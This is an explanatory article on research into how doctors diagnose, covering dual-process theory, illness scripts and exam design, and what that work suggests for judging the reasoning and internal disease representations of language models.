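# Clinical research on intuitive and analytic diagnosis, and what it offers for judging AI reasoning

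## How do doctors diagnose, and why compare an AI model with them?

Clinical reasoning is how a doctor works out what is wrong with a patient and decides what to do about it. Psychologists and medical educators have studied it since the 1970s, when researchers began to watch doctors interview patients and ask the doctors to think aloud (Schmidt and Mamede, 2020, *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*). They wanted to know what good diagnosticians do differently and whether an observer could see the difference. The same questions now arise about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can read a patient's case and write a diagnosis with reasons.

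Comparing doctors with machines is an old idea. In 1959 Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted proposed difficult clinical cases as the standard for judging computer diagnosis, and developers have used them ever since, as Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) note in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. Many of these cases come from the case conferences of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publish written accounts of real patients who were hard to diagnose. A vignette is a written case that researchers use to test doctors or models.

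### A patient with chest pain

A diagnosis is an explanation of a patient's health problem. The National Academies advise the United States government on science and medicine, and their 2015 report *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* describes the diagnostic process as a loop. The clinician gathers information, interprets it, forms a working diagnosis and asks whether the information is sufficient. If it isn't, the loop starts again.

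Suppose a 61-year-old man with high blood pressure comes to an emergency department with chest pain that began an hour ago. The doctor already has a rough idea of the likely causes from data on other patients. Chest pain accounts for more than 6.5 million emergency visits a year in the United States. The *2021 Chest Pain Guideline* (Gulati et al., 2021) reports that only 5.1% of these patients have an acute coronary syndrome, a sudden shortage of blood to the heart muscle that includes heart attacks. More than half turn out to have no heart problem.

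Doctors typically form one or a few hypotheses early in the encounter, then look for information that would confirm or refute them. For example, a doctor who sees a gray, sweating man might think of a heart attack within seconds. Schmidt and Mamede call this pattern of forming and testing hypotheses the hypothetico-deductive method.

She also thinks of other explanations. A differential diagnosis is the list of conditions that could explain a patient's findings, and the University of Washington textbook *Clinical Reasoning* describes a prioritized one as including both the most likely and the most serious conditions. For this man, acute coronary syndrome comes first, followed by a clot in the arteries of the lung, a ruptured esophagus, air trapped under pressure around a lung, and aortic dissection (a tear in the inner wall of the body's main artery). The list also includes acid reflux and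 a strained muscle, which are less dangerous.

With aortic dissection, likelihood and seriousness conflict sharply. The case report *Ventricular fibrillation arrest in aortic dissection presenting as myocardial injury* gives its frequency as about 5 in every 100,000 emergency visits. According to Gulati and colleagues, chest pain brings in 4.7% of emergency patients, and 5.1% of those have acute coronary syndrome, which implies about 240 cases in the same number of visits. Acute coronary syndrome is therefore nearly fifty times as likely. Doctors still consider dissection because it kills quickly and because the standard drugs for a heart attack can make it worse.

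The doctor now reasons from each disease back to the patient, considering what he would have felt if he had a dissection. Pain from the heart usually builds over several minutes. According to Gulati and colleagues, sudden, ripping pain that travels to the back suggests a problem with the aorta. She asks the man about his pain, and he says it started at full force and went straight through to his shoulder blades.

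An answer like that should change the probabilities, and Bayes' theorem gives the size of the change:

odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more common a finding is among people with the disease than among people without it. A different patient might have pain that gets worse when she breathes in. Inoue and Minamino (2024), in *How to Approach Patients with Acute Chest Pain*, put the ratio for that complaint below 0.2 for an acute coronary syndrome. A starting probability of 5.1% is odds of about 0.054, and multiplying by 0.2 gives 0.011, or a probability of about 1.1%. Her answer to one question lowers the probability a lot, but it is still slightly above the guideline's target of missing fewer than 1% of cases. Few doctors do this arithmetic at the bedside, but the National Academies recommend reasoning this way to avoid forgetting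 how rare or common a disease is.

Doctors run tests next, some of them while still asking questions. An electrocardiogram, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, should happen within 10 minutes of arrival, according to *Chest Pain Evaluation* (Buelt, Kennady and Arnold, 2023). The man's tracing shows the pattern that usually means a blocked coronary artery. His blood contains too much troponin, a protein that injured heart muscle releases. Kidney failure and lung clots also raise troponin, so one high result cannot establish an acute coronary syndrome, and doctors repeat the measurement one to three hours later. His chest X-ray looks normal, but that does not rule out a dissection, which does not always widen the central shadow on the film.

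Most of the evidence now favors a heart attack, and the usual treatment includes drugs that stop blood from clotting. Before giving them, the doctor checks whether her leading diagnosis explains all her findings, a step the National Academies call diagnostic verification. A heart attack doesn't explain the back pain or the sudden start. A dissection would explain both, and it could also explain the tracing, because a tear can extend into a coronary artery, as the review *Can FoCUS Speed Up the Management of Acute Coronary Syndrome* describes. In a retrospective study the review cites, about 20% of patients with a dissection involving the first part of the aorta had received anti-clotting drugs before surgery, and they died in hospital more often than those who had not. The doctor withholds the drugs and orders an ultrasound of the heart and a CT scan. The scan shows the tear, and she calls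 the surgeons.

She needed only to reduce her doubt enough to choose the next step, and how much is enough depends on the harm that a wrong treatment, or a delay for another test, would do. If she had accepted the heart attack diagnosis based on the tracing and looked no further, she would have made an error called premature closure, which is to accept a diagnosis and stop testing alternatives before the evidence justifies it. Doctors initially miss as many as one in three dissections.

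### Two modes of thinking

The doctor's first thought of a heart attack and her later question about the aorta seem to be different kinds of mental act. In dual-process theory, they belong to two different modes of thinking. System 1 is fast, automatic and largely unconscious. It works by recognizing patterns, as when a doctor sees a bull's-eye rash and thinks of Lyme disease. System 2 is slow, deliberate and conscious. It relies heavily on working memory, which holds the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once, and it lets a doctor work out what would follow if a hypothesis were true.

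Recognition can be very fast. Schmidt and Mamede cite experiments in which radiologists detected abnormalities in medical images with about 70% accuracy after 200 milliseconds. Fast diagnosis probably works by matching the patient to stored outlines of diseases, which researchers call illness scripts. A doctor may need nothing more if one script fits well, but she has to reason through the case if several fit or none does.

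Psychologists disagree about how the two modes interact. Some think they run side by side all the time, while others think System 1 supplies a default answer, which System 2 may override. Researchers also disagree about whether errors come from System 1's shortcuts or from gaps in the doctor's knowledge, which slower thought would not fill. The labels "fast" and "slow" therefore describe how a thought arises, not whether it is correct.

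### What a language model does with the same case

A language model is a program that calculates how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is to follow a given text. It writes by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. Its developers set the numbers inside the program by training it on enormous amounts of text, then train it further to favor answers that people find useful. Given a vignette of the man with chest pain, it produces a ranked differential diagnosis in this way.

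A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. At first, researchers obtained it by prompting models to think step by step, as Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2022) did with medical questions in *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* An expert review of the resulting text found that InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, could often read the question properly, recall the relevant knowledge and reason with it. A reasoning model needs no such prompt, because its developers trained it to write a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was an early example.

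The intermediate text a model writes can affect its answer, because the model computes each next word from the text so far. A sentence such as "a heart attack does not explain the back pain" can therefore push the answer toward dissection. But the model can also write that sentence without changing the answer, and a reader cannot tell from the text alone which happened.

Someone reading a doctor's notes, like someone reading an AI model's answer, sees a conclusion and some reasons but not the process that led to the conclusion. This is the main reason to apply the clinical research to models. Medical educators have spent decades trying to judge hidden reasoning from its visible results, and some of their failures are instructive.

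### Three meanings of "sound reasoning"

Someone who calls a diagnosis well reasoned may mean that the method behind it reliably gives right answers. They may instead mean that the facts in the stated argument are correct and support the conclusion. Or they may mean that the stated argument is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the answer. "Expressed reasoning" is a neutral term for the stated reasons, whether or not they produced the answer.

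People easily confuse these three meanings because all three hold for a good doctor on a good day. But suppose three other people see the man with chest pain before anyone has asked him how the pain began.

The first is a senior physician who recognizes a dissection almost at once. He has seen many, and something in the man's posture and manner resembles them. When he has this feeling, he is nearly always right. When a student asks how he knew, he says the heart can't be the cause because nitroglycerin, a drug that widens the blood vessels, did nothing for the pain. That is a bad argument, and Gulati and colleagues advise against using the response to nitroglycerin as a diagnostic criterion. His expressed reasoning is also unfaithful, because he made the diagnosis by a different and reliable method, which was recognizing a resemblance to past cases.

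The second is a resident who has treated two heart attacks that evening and decides on a third as soon as he sees the man's color. He then writes a plausible case in the chart: the man is 61, has high blood pressure, is sweating, and has a typical tracing and a raised troponin, and heart attacks are nearly fifty times as common as dissections. These statements are all true, and a cardiologist who read the chart would probably accept the inference, since the chart contains nothing about the man's back. The recorded facts support the diagnosis, but it is wrong. The resident reached it by repeating his last diagnosis, which is an unreliable habit, and assembled his reasons afterward.

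The third is a medical student who says, "I thought it was a heart attack because the last patient had one." This is a worthless argument for the diagnosis and a dangerous way to make one, but it accurately describes how the student reached it.

Each meaning needs a different check. Testing whether a method is reliable takes many cases and their true outcomes. Judging an argument takes a competent reader with access to the facts. Neither check establishes faithfulness, which requires finding out what produced the answer, for example by changing the supposed reason and seeing whether the answer changes. This is hard to do with doctors, because nobody can make a doctor forget a patient before showing her the same case again. But an experimenter can easily delete the back pain from the vignette and run a model again in a fresh session, as many times as the budget allows.

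### Why accuracy no longer settles the matter

When diagnostic programs performed poorly, their wrong answers were enough to show that something in them had failed. Wrong answers are now becoming rarer. In a study widely covered by the press in 2026, Brodeur and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1 model gave the exact or a very close diagnosis at emergency triage in 65.8% of cases, compared with 54.4% and 48.1% for two attending physicians. Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* that a diagnostic system Microsoft presented in October 2026 was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases.

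Results like these cover only part of the diagnostic loop. In *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026), Adam Rodman, one of the researchers on the emergency study, says that models are very good at integrating information a physician has selected from other sources and at collecting information from a patient in conversation. He considers them poor at the rest of the work, such as examining the patient. In the chest-pain case, a model could have asked the man how the pain began and where it spread, but someone at the bedside would have had to notice that he was gray and sweating.

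A high score can also hide the failures that matter most. At the frequencies above, if a method answered "acute coronary syndrome" for every emergency visit caused by either that or a dissection, it would be right about 98% of the time but miss every dissection.

When a doctor disagrees with a model that is usually more accurate than she is, she also cannot use her own answer to judge whether the model is right. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found only one randomized trial in which doctors used a language model for open-ended diagnosis. In that trial, doctors with access to GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. It is unclear why access helped so little, but the doctors may not have been able to tell from what the model wrote when to trust it over themselves.

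## What do expert diagnosticians know that novices do not?

The psychologists who began to study diagnosis in the 1970s expected experts to have a better method than novices. If researchers could identify that method, medical schools could teach it and examiners could check whether students used it. In *Problem solving skills versus knowledge acquisition*, Servant-Miklos (2018) traces this expectation to the computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had described people as general problem solvers whose methods do not depend on what the problem is about. Studies of doctors gave this view little support.

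### Experts and novices use the same method

In the best-known study, *Medical Problem Solving* (Elstein, 1978), Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka at Michigan State University compared outstanding physicians with average ones and found almost none of the differences they had predicted. According to *The influence of medical expertise, case typicality, and illness script component* (Custers, Boshuizen and Schmidt, 1996), the measures that did not separate the two groups included how soon physicians formed a first hypothesis, how many hypotheses they considered, and what share of the critical findings they uncovered. Even students who had not yet started clinical work formed hypotheses early.

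The groups differed in how good their hypotheses were. Howard Barrows and colleagues found in 1982 that randomly selected general physicians almost always settled on the correct diagnosis when it was among their first hypotheses, but missed it in about six of seven cases when it was not. Some of this gap probably reflects the difficulty of the cases, since the right diagnosis in an unusual case is both slower to come to mind and harder to confirm. But the result fits the chest-pain example, where a doctor has no particular reason to ask how the pain began unless he has thought of aortic dissection.

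### Content specificity

Elstein's group also found that a doctor's performance on one case was a poor predictor of her performance on the next. They called this content specificity, and according to Schmidt and Mamede, it appears even when both cases come from the same specialty.

Exams gave the same result. From the 1960s, medical schools used paper simulations called patient management problems, in which a student read a patient's complaint, chose what to ask and do, and received a score for each action. Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth (2019), in *Assessment in the context of problem-based learning*, put the correlation between a student's scores on different problems at 0.1 to 0.2. Squared, those correlations mean that scores on one problem account for only 1% to 4% of the variation in scores on another.

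A standard formula in testing, the Spearman–Brown formula, shows what this means for an examiner. If scores on any two cases correlate at r, an exam with n cases has this reliability:

reliability = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

A reliability of 1 would mean that a second exam of the same kind ranked the candidates identically, and 0.8 is a common target. Reaching 0.8 takes 16 cases if r is 0.2 and 36 cases if r is 0.1. An examiner who watches a student handle one patient, however closely, learns very little about how the student will handle others.

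Content specificity was hard to reconcile with a general diagnostic skill, because a doctor with such a skill should do fairly well on most cases. Poor scoring can also produce low correlations, and these simulations were poorly scored because experts chose different routes through the same problem and gave different credit for each decision. However, van der Vleuten and Schuwirth report that content specificity later turned up in almost every kind of assessment. In *Clinical Reasoning*, Gruppen (2017) contrasts medicine with games, mathematics and logic, where a fairly small number of rules was enough to solve the problems that psychologists studied. The correlations are still above zero, so general ability may contribute something.

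Some people still believed in a teachable general method. Barrows argued for one in a popular 1980 book, and McMaster University in Canada rebuilt its medical curriculum around problem-solving between 1977 and 1984, partly under his influence. According to Servant-Miklos, McMaster abandoned that approach in 1993 because so many of its students were failing the national medical exam. McMaster's experience counts against the idea that students can learn to diagnose without learning a lot about diseases, though it was not a controlled experiment.

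### Exams that rewarded thoroughness

Patient management problems also gave points for each reasonable question, which rewarded students who asked all of them. An experienced doctor who suspects a dissection might ask four questions and order a scan. On a thirty-item checklist, she would score 4, while a student who works through most of the list would score 25, even if he never finds out what is wrong.

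*A Cognitive Perspective on Medical Expertise* (Schmidt, Norman and Boshuizen, 1990) lists falling scores on certain measures of clinical reasoning among the well-documented effects of growing expertise. The problem seen in paper simulations also appeared in the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which candidates move between stations and often interview actors who play patients. *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) found that experienced family physicians scored below residents and students on checklists, although examiners' overall ratings placed them higher. In a follow-up, Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (*The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*, 2002) videotaped 14 clinical students, 14 residents and 14 family physicians to see how experts interview differently.

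Thoroughness does matter in diagnosis. The resident in the earlier example diagnosed a heart attack because he never asked about the man's back. But a grader who only counted his questions could not distinguish that omission from a harmless one. Checklists can still track the progress of trainees, who are learning what to ask, but they work badly for comparing a trainee with an expert who knows which questions can be skipped. A grader would learn even less from counting a language model's questions, because the model can easily produce a long list.

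Examiners moved toward short cases that test a few important decisions. According to van der Vleuten and Schuwirth, these cases seemed to measure mainly the decision rather than the reasoning behind it. The script concordance test was one later attempt to measure that reasoning.

### Illness scripts

If experts and novices use the same method, the difference probably lies in what they know and how they organize it. In *LCS*, a 1984 chapter, Feltovich, Johnson and colleagues looked for this difference among 12 people at the University of Minnesota who diagnosed heart defects in children. The four students had each cared for 25 to 30 such patients, and the two most experienced cardiologists had each seen between 5,000 and 10,000. All 12 thought aloud through four real cases. Some cases began with strong clues to the wrong disease and later contradicted it, so that only someone who knew precisely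 what to expect from that disease would give it up.

The researchers expected novices to know the textbook version of each disease, with few links between diseases and only a vague idea of how much patients vary. They expected experts to know many variants and to group diseases that look alike. They found consistent differences between the levels of experience, but the study had only four people at each level.

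This work borrowed heavily from artificial intelligence. Its disease models resembled the "frames" that Marvin Minsky had proposed in 1975 as a way for computers to store knowledge, and one member of the team wrote a program that simulated an expert cardiologist. The term "script" has a similar history. Roger Schank and Robert Abelson used it in 1977 for stored knowledge of familiar events, such as a visit to a restaurant. According to *Thirty years of illness scripts* (Custers, 2015), the idea entered medicine through attempts to build diagnostic computer systems. Researchers who now look for illness scripts in language models are applying a concept that came partly from computing.

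A restaurant script has slots, such as the waiter, the menu and the bill. Some slots are always present and others vary. Someone who hears that a friend went to a restaurant assumes there was a menu unless told otherwise, because the script supplies a default value. In 1984 Paul Feltovich and Barrows proposed that doctors store their knowledge of each disease in a similar form, with three parts. Enabling conditions are facts about the patient that make the disease more or less likely, such as age, occupation and medical history. The fault is what has gone wrong in the body. The consequences are the resulting complaints, signs and symptoms.

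A doctor's script for aortic dissection might look like this:

| Part of the script | Aortic dissection |
|---|---|
| Enabling conditions | Usually over 60, more often a man, with years of high blood pressure. In a younger patient: an inherited disorder of connective tissue such as Marfan syndrome, a known bulge in the aorta, or cocaine use. |
| Fault | The inner layer of the aorta tears. Blood enters the wall under pressure and forces its layers apart. The split can close off branches of the aorta, reach the coronary arteries or leak into the sac around the heart. |
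| Consequences | Severe pain in the chest or back that is at its worst from the start. Sometimes a weaker pulse in one arm, a new heart murmur, fainting, or weakness on one side of the body. Sometimes a widened shadow on the chest X-ray. |

The doctor uses the script to work out what to expect and therefore what to ask. The 61-year-old man with high blood pressure fits the first row, and the default in the third row prompts her to ask how his pain began. His answer fills the slot, but a different one would have made the script less likely to apply.

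Unlike a diner following a restaurant script, a doctor does not know which illness script applies. Several may fit, and each finding makes some more probable and others less. The link between enabling conditions and the fault is also only probabilistic. Custers and colleagues point out that heavy drinking makes pancreatitis more likely, but a particular drinker's pancreatitis may have another cause.

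### What happens to textbook knowledge

Medical students first learn diseases as chains of cause and effect. In acute bacterial endocarditis, for example, bacteria enter the blood and settle on a heart valve. The valve becomes inflamed and starts to leak, and infected fragments can break off and block blood vessels elsewhere. Schmidt, Norman and Boshuizen proposed that experienced doctors rarely reason through such chains, because their scripts contain relatively little about causes and a lot about how patients with the disease present.

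Schmidt and Boshuizen (1993), in *On Acquiring Expertise in Medicine*, call this compression "encapsulation." After a doctor has worked through the same chain many times, one broad concept, such as sepsis, replaces the detailed steps. The steps remain in memory, and she can return to them when a case is difficult.

Early evidence came from a 1988 experiment in which Schmidt and colleagues asked people at five levels of training, from first-year health sciences students to specialists in internal medicine, to study a case of endocarditis, recall it and explain it. Fourth-year medical students recalled the most, even more than the specialists. The students also tried to explain almost every finding, while the specialists used a few broad concepts and did not mention bacteria or inflammation. With less time to study the case, the students lost their advantage in recall, perhaps because they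 could no longer work through the mechanisms.

A second experiment tested that explanation more directly. Participants spent either 30 seconds or three and a half minutes recalling what they knew about endocarditis, then had 30 seconds to read the case. The longer preparation helped students remember more of the case but made no difference for specialists.

These results don't rule out that specialists have simply forgotten their basic science. To check, Boshuizen and Schmidt gave 20 people at different levels of expertise a set of cards describing a patient with pancreatitis. Participants thought aloud as they read and afterward explained the underlying biology. Experts who had forgotten the biology should have given thin explanations, while experts who still knew it but no longer used it should have given explanations that had little to do with what they had said while diagnosing. Instead,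 the overlap between what participants said while diagnosing and what they said when explaining rose from 14.9% among novices to 56.2% among experts, as encapsulation predicts. This is reasonable evidence but not conclusive, because experts might build the later explanation around words they have just used.

If the theory is right, an experienced doctor's short explanation is poor evidence that she knows little. The explanation may also leave out some of her thinking, because expert clinicians often use their diagnostic strategies unconsciously (Eva, 2004).

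### Tests of the script theory

Students can learn from a book that dissection is more common in people with high blood pressure, but script theory predicts that they need to see patients before they can use such enabling conditions to think of the diagnosis. In a 1988 study that supports this, Pieter Hobus and colleagues gave doctors either a complaint alone or the complaint with the patient's background. The background improved the accuracy of recent graduates by about 37% and that of experienced family physicians by about 75%.

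Custers and colleagues tested the idea in 1996 with 30 sixth-year Dutch medical students and 30 family physicians. The experimenter named a disease, and the participant read a short case on a computer, one statement at a time, then said whether the patient had the disease and how probable it was. Each of the 16 diseases had four versions of the case, which combined a typical or atypical background with typical or atypical symptoms. A few extra cases contradicted the named disease.

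| Background | Symptoms | Reading time, students (ms per word) | Reading time, physicians (ms per word) | Estimated probability, students | Estimated probability, physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | Typical | 230 | 190 | 73% | 80% |
| Atypical | Typical | 240 | 221 | 62% | 60% |
| Typical | Atypical | 253 | 224 | 53% | 57% |
| Atypical | Atypical | 268 | 232 | 41% | 41% |
| Contradictory | Contradictory | 246 | 218 | 12% | 8% |

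Physicians read faster than students, and both groups read typical cases fastest. Both also read contradictory cases faster than wholly atypical ones, presumably because they soon rejected the named disease and stopped trying to make the case fit. These results are consistent with readers comparing each case with a stored outline.

The evidence was weaker for the prediction about enabling conditions. A typical background was expected to speed up physicians more than students, but the main analysis found no reliable difference. A further analysis suggested that physicians read typical symptoms especially fast after a typical background, but that result narrowly missed statistical significance. The probability estimates supported the prediction more clearly. Averaged over the four versions, a typical background raised physicians' estimates by about 18 percentage points and students' by about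 12. Custers and colleagues called the effects relatively small and in need of confirmation. The experimenter also named the disease in advance, so the study provides little evidence about how doctors think of a disease in the first place, which is where experts seem to have their advantage.

In a second study, *The Role of Illness Scripts in the Development of Medical Diagnostic Expertise*, Custers, Boshuizen and Schmidt (1998) interviewed 90 people, from fourth-year students to family physicians, about a series of diseases. Half described a typical patient with each disease, and the other half described its "clinical picture," a phrase that does not hint at the patient's background. The analysis covered 17 diseases.

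When asked for the clinical picture, fourth-year students mentioned an average of 0.68 enabling conditions per disease and family physicians 1.57, with the other groups in between. Across both versions of the question, statements about the fault fell with experience from 1.81 to 0.57 per disease, as encapsulation predicts. When asked for a typical patient, however, doctors training in family medicine mentioned more enabling conditions than experienced physicians (2.97 against 2.47), which the researchers had not expected. They concluded that people with moderate experience know the enabling conditions but tend to mention them only when the question suggests they are relevant.

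Experience with patients seemed to matter most at the beginning. Among sixth-year students, the number of patients seen correlated at 0.63 with the number of enabling conditions mentioned, but the correlation was close to zero among the more experienced groups. The first few patients may teach the most, but the near-zero correlation may also reflect the questionnaire's cap of 20 patients per disease, which made it hard to distinguish between experienced doctors. The researchers also counted statements whether or not they were correct, so the study shows what doctors think of when they hear the name of a disease, not how accurate their scripts are.

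### Scripts or remembered patients?

A script summarizes many patients. A doctor might instead remember individual patients and diagnose a new patient by their resemblance to an earlier one. On this rival account, experts have an advantage because they remember more examples.

Typical cases are easy on both the script account and the stored-example account, because they match the script's defaults and also resemble many earlier patients. They therefore cannot show which account is right. A better test compares two new cases with the same diagnosis, only one of which looks like a case the doctor has seen before. If the doctor relies only on a general script, the earlier case should help equally with both.

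Brooks, Norman and Allen (1991), in *Role of Specific Similarity in a Medical Diagnostic Task*, ran three experiments of this kind, in which residents and general practitioners diagnosed skin disorders. An earlier case helped more with a new case that resembled it than with a different-looking case of the same disease. The effect was still present after two weeks. It was much the same whether the doctors gave a quick first impression or argued for several alternatives before choosing. They picked from a list that always included the right answer, so the earlier case was not simply reminding them of the disease's name. *The Non-Analytical Basis of Clinical Reasoning* estimates that resemblance to a particular earlier case accounts for about 30% of diagnosis in studies of dermatology.

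Examples matter even when doctors are supposed to be following rules. Allen, Brooks and colleagues (1988), in *Effect of prior examples on rule-based diagnostic performance*, found that the examples used to teach diagnostic rules substantially affected later accuracy. Examples can also mislead. Norman, Rosenthal and colleagues (1989) attribute some errors by dermatologists to confusion with similar cases they had seen before.

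These experiments show that doctors use remembered cases, but not that they lack scripts. One set of results is hard for either account to explain. Norman, Brooks and colleagues (1988), in *Improvement in Medical Expertise Independent of Stable Knowledge*, showed 100 slides of common skin conditions to six residents, six general practitioners and six dermatologists. The error rates were 44%, 33% and 14.5%. If experience mainly fills the memory with typical patients, or mainly sharpens the defaults in a script, experts should have improved most on typical slides. But after adjusting for the number of slides of each kind, typical slides accounted for about 40% of the errors in all three groups, so experts had improved on typical and atypical slides in the same proportion.

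In a second experiment, general practitioners diagnosed a mix of new slides and slides they had seen at least four weeks earlier. They made errors on 31% of the typical slides they had seen before and 46% of the new typical ones. For atypical slides, the rates were 48% and 60%. One brief exposure therefore reduced errors considerably, although remembering a particular picture is easier than recognizing a new patient who resembles an old one. Norman and colleagues suggested that the examples a doctor recalls depend on context, such as what she has just been looking at, as well as on how many she has stored.

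Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman found signs of both kinds of knowledge. They trained 12 students who had not yet started clinical work, then tested them on cases that varied separately in typicality and in similarity to the training cases. Both factors affected performance. Relying on similarity helped the students, especially with atypical cases, while residents did better with an analytic approach. This is a little surprising if one expects experts to rely more than novices on remembered patients.

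Schmidt and Mamede think that scripts and remembered patients probably coexist, which seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence. Schmidt and Boshuizen's own theory already includes both, because in it a script filled in for one patient stays in memory as a record of that patient. But a theory with both can explain almost any result unless it also predicts when doctors use each. Which one the evidence favors may also depend on the kind of medicine. Most of the support for stored examples comes from pictures of skin, where resemblance is easy to see, while the studies by Custers and colleagues used verbal descriptions of diseases from general practice.

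A more decisive experiment would vary details that no sensible script contains, such as the patient's clothes or the room. If those details changed the diagnosis, the doctor would have to be drawing on a particular memory. A general summary would be the better explanation if only medically relevant features affected performance. But experimenters control only the few cases they show a doctor, and have no record of the thousands of patients the doctor saw before the study.

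## Do language models store diseases the way doctors do?

Script theory is in some ways easier to test on language models than on doctors, because researchers can examine and alter the calculations inside some models, which nobody can do with a doctor's memory.

If a model stores diseases as scripts, as doctors seem to, the theory predicts that it will do better on typical presentations than on atypical ones, because a script describes the usual form of a disease. Its diagnosis should also depend on who the patient is, because scripts include enabling conditions. And because a script supplies default values, a few findings should be enough for the model to fill in the rest of the disease, including signs nobody has mentioned.

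Better results on typical cases and sensitivity to age or sex are weak evidence for a script, because a program that only counted how often words occur together in medical texts would show both. The prediction about default values is more demanding. Some findings must activate an internal representation of the disease, which must then produce the expectation of other findings, so testing the prediction requires examining the model's internals.

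### One diagnosis from the inside

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced one such case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Their prompt described a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98 and her liver enzymes were slightly high. They asked the model for the one other symptom most worth asking about. Its most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy disorder involving high blood pressure. The prompt did not contain the word "preeclampsia."

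The units inside a model usually respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a more readable substitute for part of the model, with about 30 million "features," many of which respond to a single recognizable concept. They labeled features by looking at the texts that activated them, then drew a graph of how the features affected one another on this prompt.

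Features for the pregnancy, pain, headache, blood pressure and liver results became active first. Together they activated features for preeclampsia, some of which respond most strongly to the word itself. The pregnancy features contributed by far the most, followed by the blood pressure features. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, a competing explanation, became active at the same time. The preeclampsia features then activated features for further signs of the disease, including the two in the model's most likely answers.

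This looks a lot like a script. Pregnancy is an enabling condition, and the visual disturbances are a default value for a slot the prompt left empty. The researchers' summary of the graph doesn't include a fault (the disease mechanism), but the question may not have required one.

The graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers checked it by suppressing the preeclampsia features in the original. The features for other signs of preeclampsia switched off, and the model's most likely answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease. This counts against a simpler explanation, that the model links pregnancy and high blood pressure directly to visual disturbances without representing the disease. If it did, suppressing the preeclampsia features should not have changed the answer.

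Further examples gave less clear results. In one, a woman developed a sudden, severe headache at the gym. Features for bleeding around the brain led the model to ask about neck stiffness, but features for meningitis, an unlikely diagnosis, also became active. In another, a young woman had a fever and a stiff neck, and the meningitis features led the model to ask about a rash, as expected.

The last patient was a 45-year-old man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, which suggest heart failure. The model asked about chest pain. Its heart failure features received input from the swollen ankles and breathlessness, but its features for acute coronary syndrome received only weak input from any of the symptoms. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model had compared how likely chest pain was under the two diagnoses. Asking about chest pain is sensible, so someone who saw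 only the model's answer would have had no reason to question how it was chosen.

These examples show that a model can reach a diagnosis through an internal representation of the disease, but they provide very little evidence about how often it does. The researchers chose cases in which their method worked, and they estimate that it gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. Even though the patients had textbook symptoms, the model seemed to use many rules of thumb in parallel, some of them medically dubious.

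### Disease groups in open models

A larger study appeared in October 2026. Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, examined 11 models from the Qwen and Gemma families, whose internal numbers are public. They used 8,617 hospital discharge summaries, which medical coders had already labeled by diagnosis, and sorted them into 17 broad categories such as circulatory and respiratory disease. For each category they calculated, in simplified form:

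direction = average internal activity on notes in the category − average on all other notes

They also looked for single features that could distinguish a category from the rest. They scored each feature by its AUC, the chance that a random note from the category activates the feature more than a random note from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5. The best features scored 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen models and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma models.

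These features seem to depend on the description of an illness, as a script would, and not just on its name. The researchers took the ten best features for each category and gave the Qwen models only the name of a diagnosis, such as "acute myocardial infarction." On average, the name activated two to three of the ten, while notes from a neighboring category activated fewer than one. However, doctors write discharge summaries after diagnosing and treating the patient, so the features may partly respond to the treatment.

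Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested whether the models use these directions by adding the correct one to a model's internal activity while it chose among the 17 categories. The probability of the right answer rose by 4 to 8 percentage points in the Qwen models but by less than 2 points in the Gemma models, and in two of the Gemma models the change was statistically indistinguishable from zero. When three models wrote a diagnosis in their own words, adding the correct direction produced one or two more right categories per hundred cases, and adding a wrong direction made the results worse. The effect is probably real in most of the models, but small.

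The categories are also far too broad to be illness scripts. A heart attack and an aortic dissection both count as circulatory disease, so this study cannot show whether a model stores them separately. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) describes a narrower feature that responds to mentions of taste, including loss of taste after nerve damage, but a feature for one symptom is at most part of a script.

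### Questions that punish the usual answer

Strong default values should sometimes lead a model to the wrong answer. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar solution comes to mind and blocks a better one. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces mARC-QA, a test of 100 multiple-choice questions written to provoke this effect.

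In one question, a patient born without a brain takes blood thinners and has become less alert. Blood thinners and reduced alertness together usually suggest bleeding in the brain, and the next step is usually a CT scan of the head, but this patient cannot have a brain bleed. The right answer is to gather more information, an option that just over half of the questions offer. In another question, which involves an unreliable blood pressure reading, OpenAI's o1 recommended a forehead cuff, a device that does not exist.

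Five physicians averaged 66% on the test, while the four best models, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, scored between 48% and 52%. The models were also overconfident, repeatedly giving the same wrong answer when the researchers asked a question more than once.

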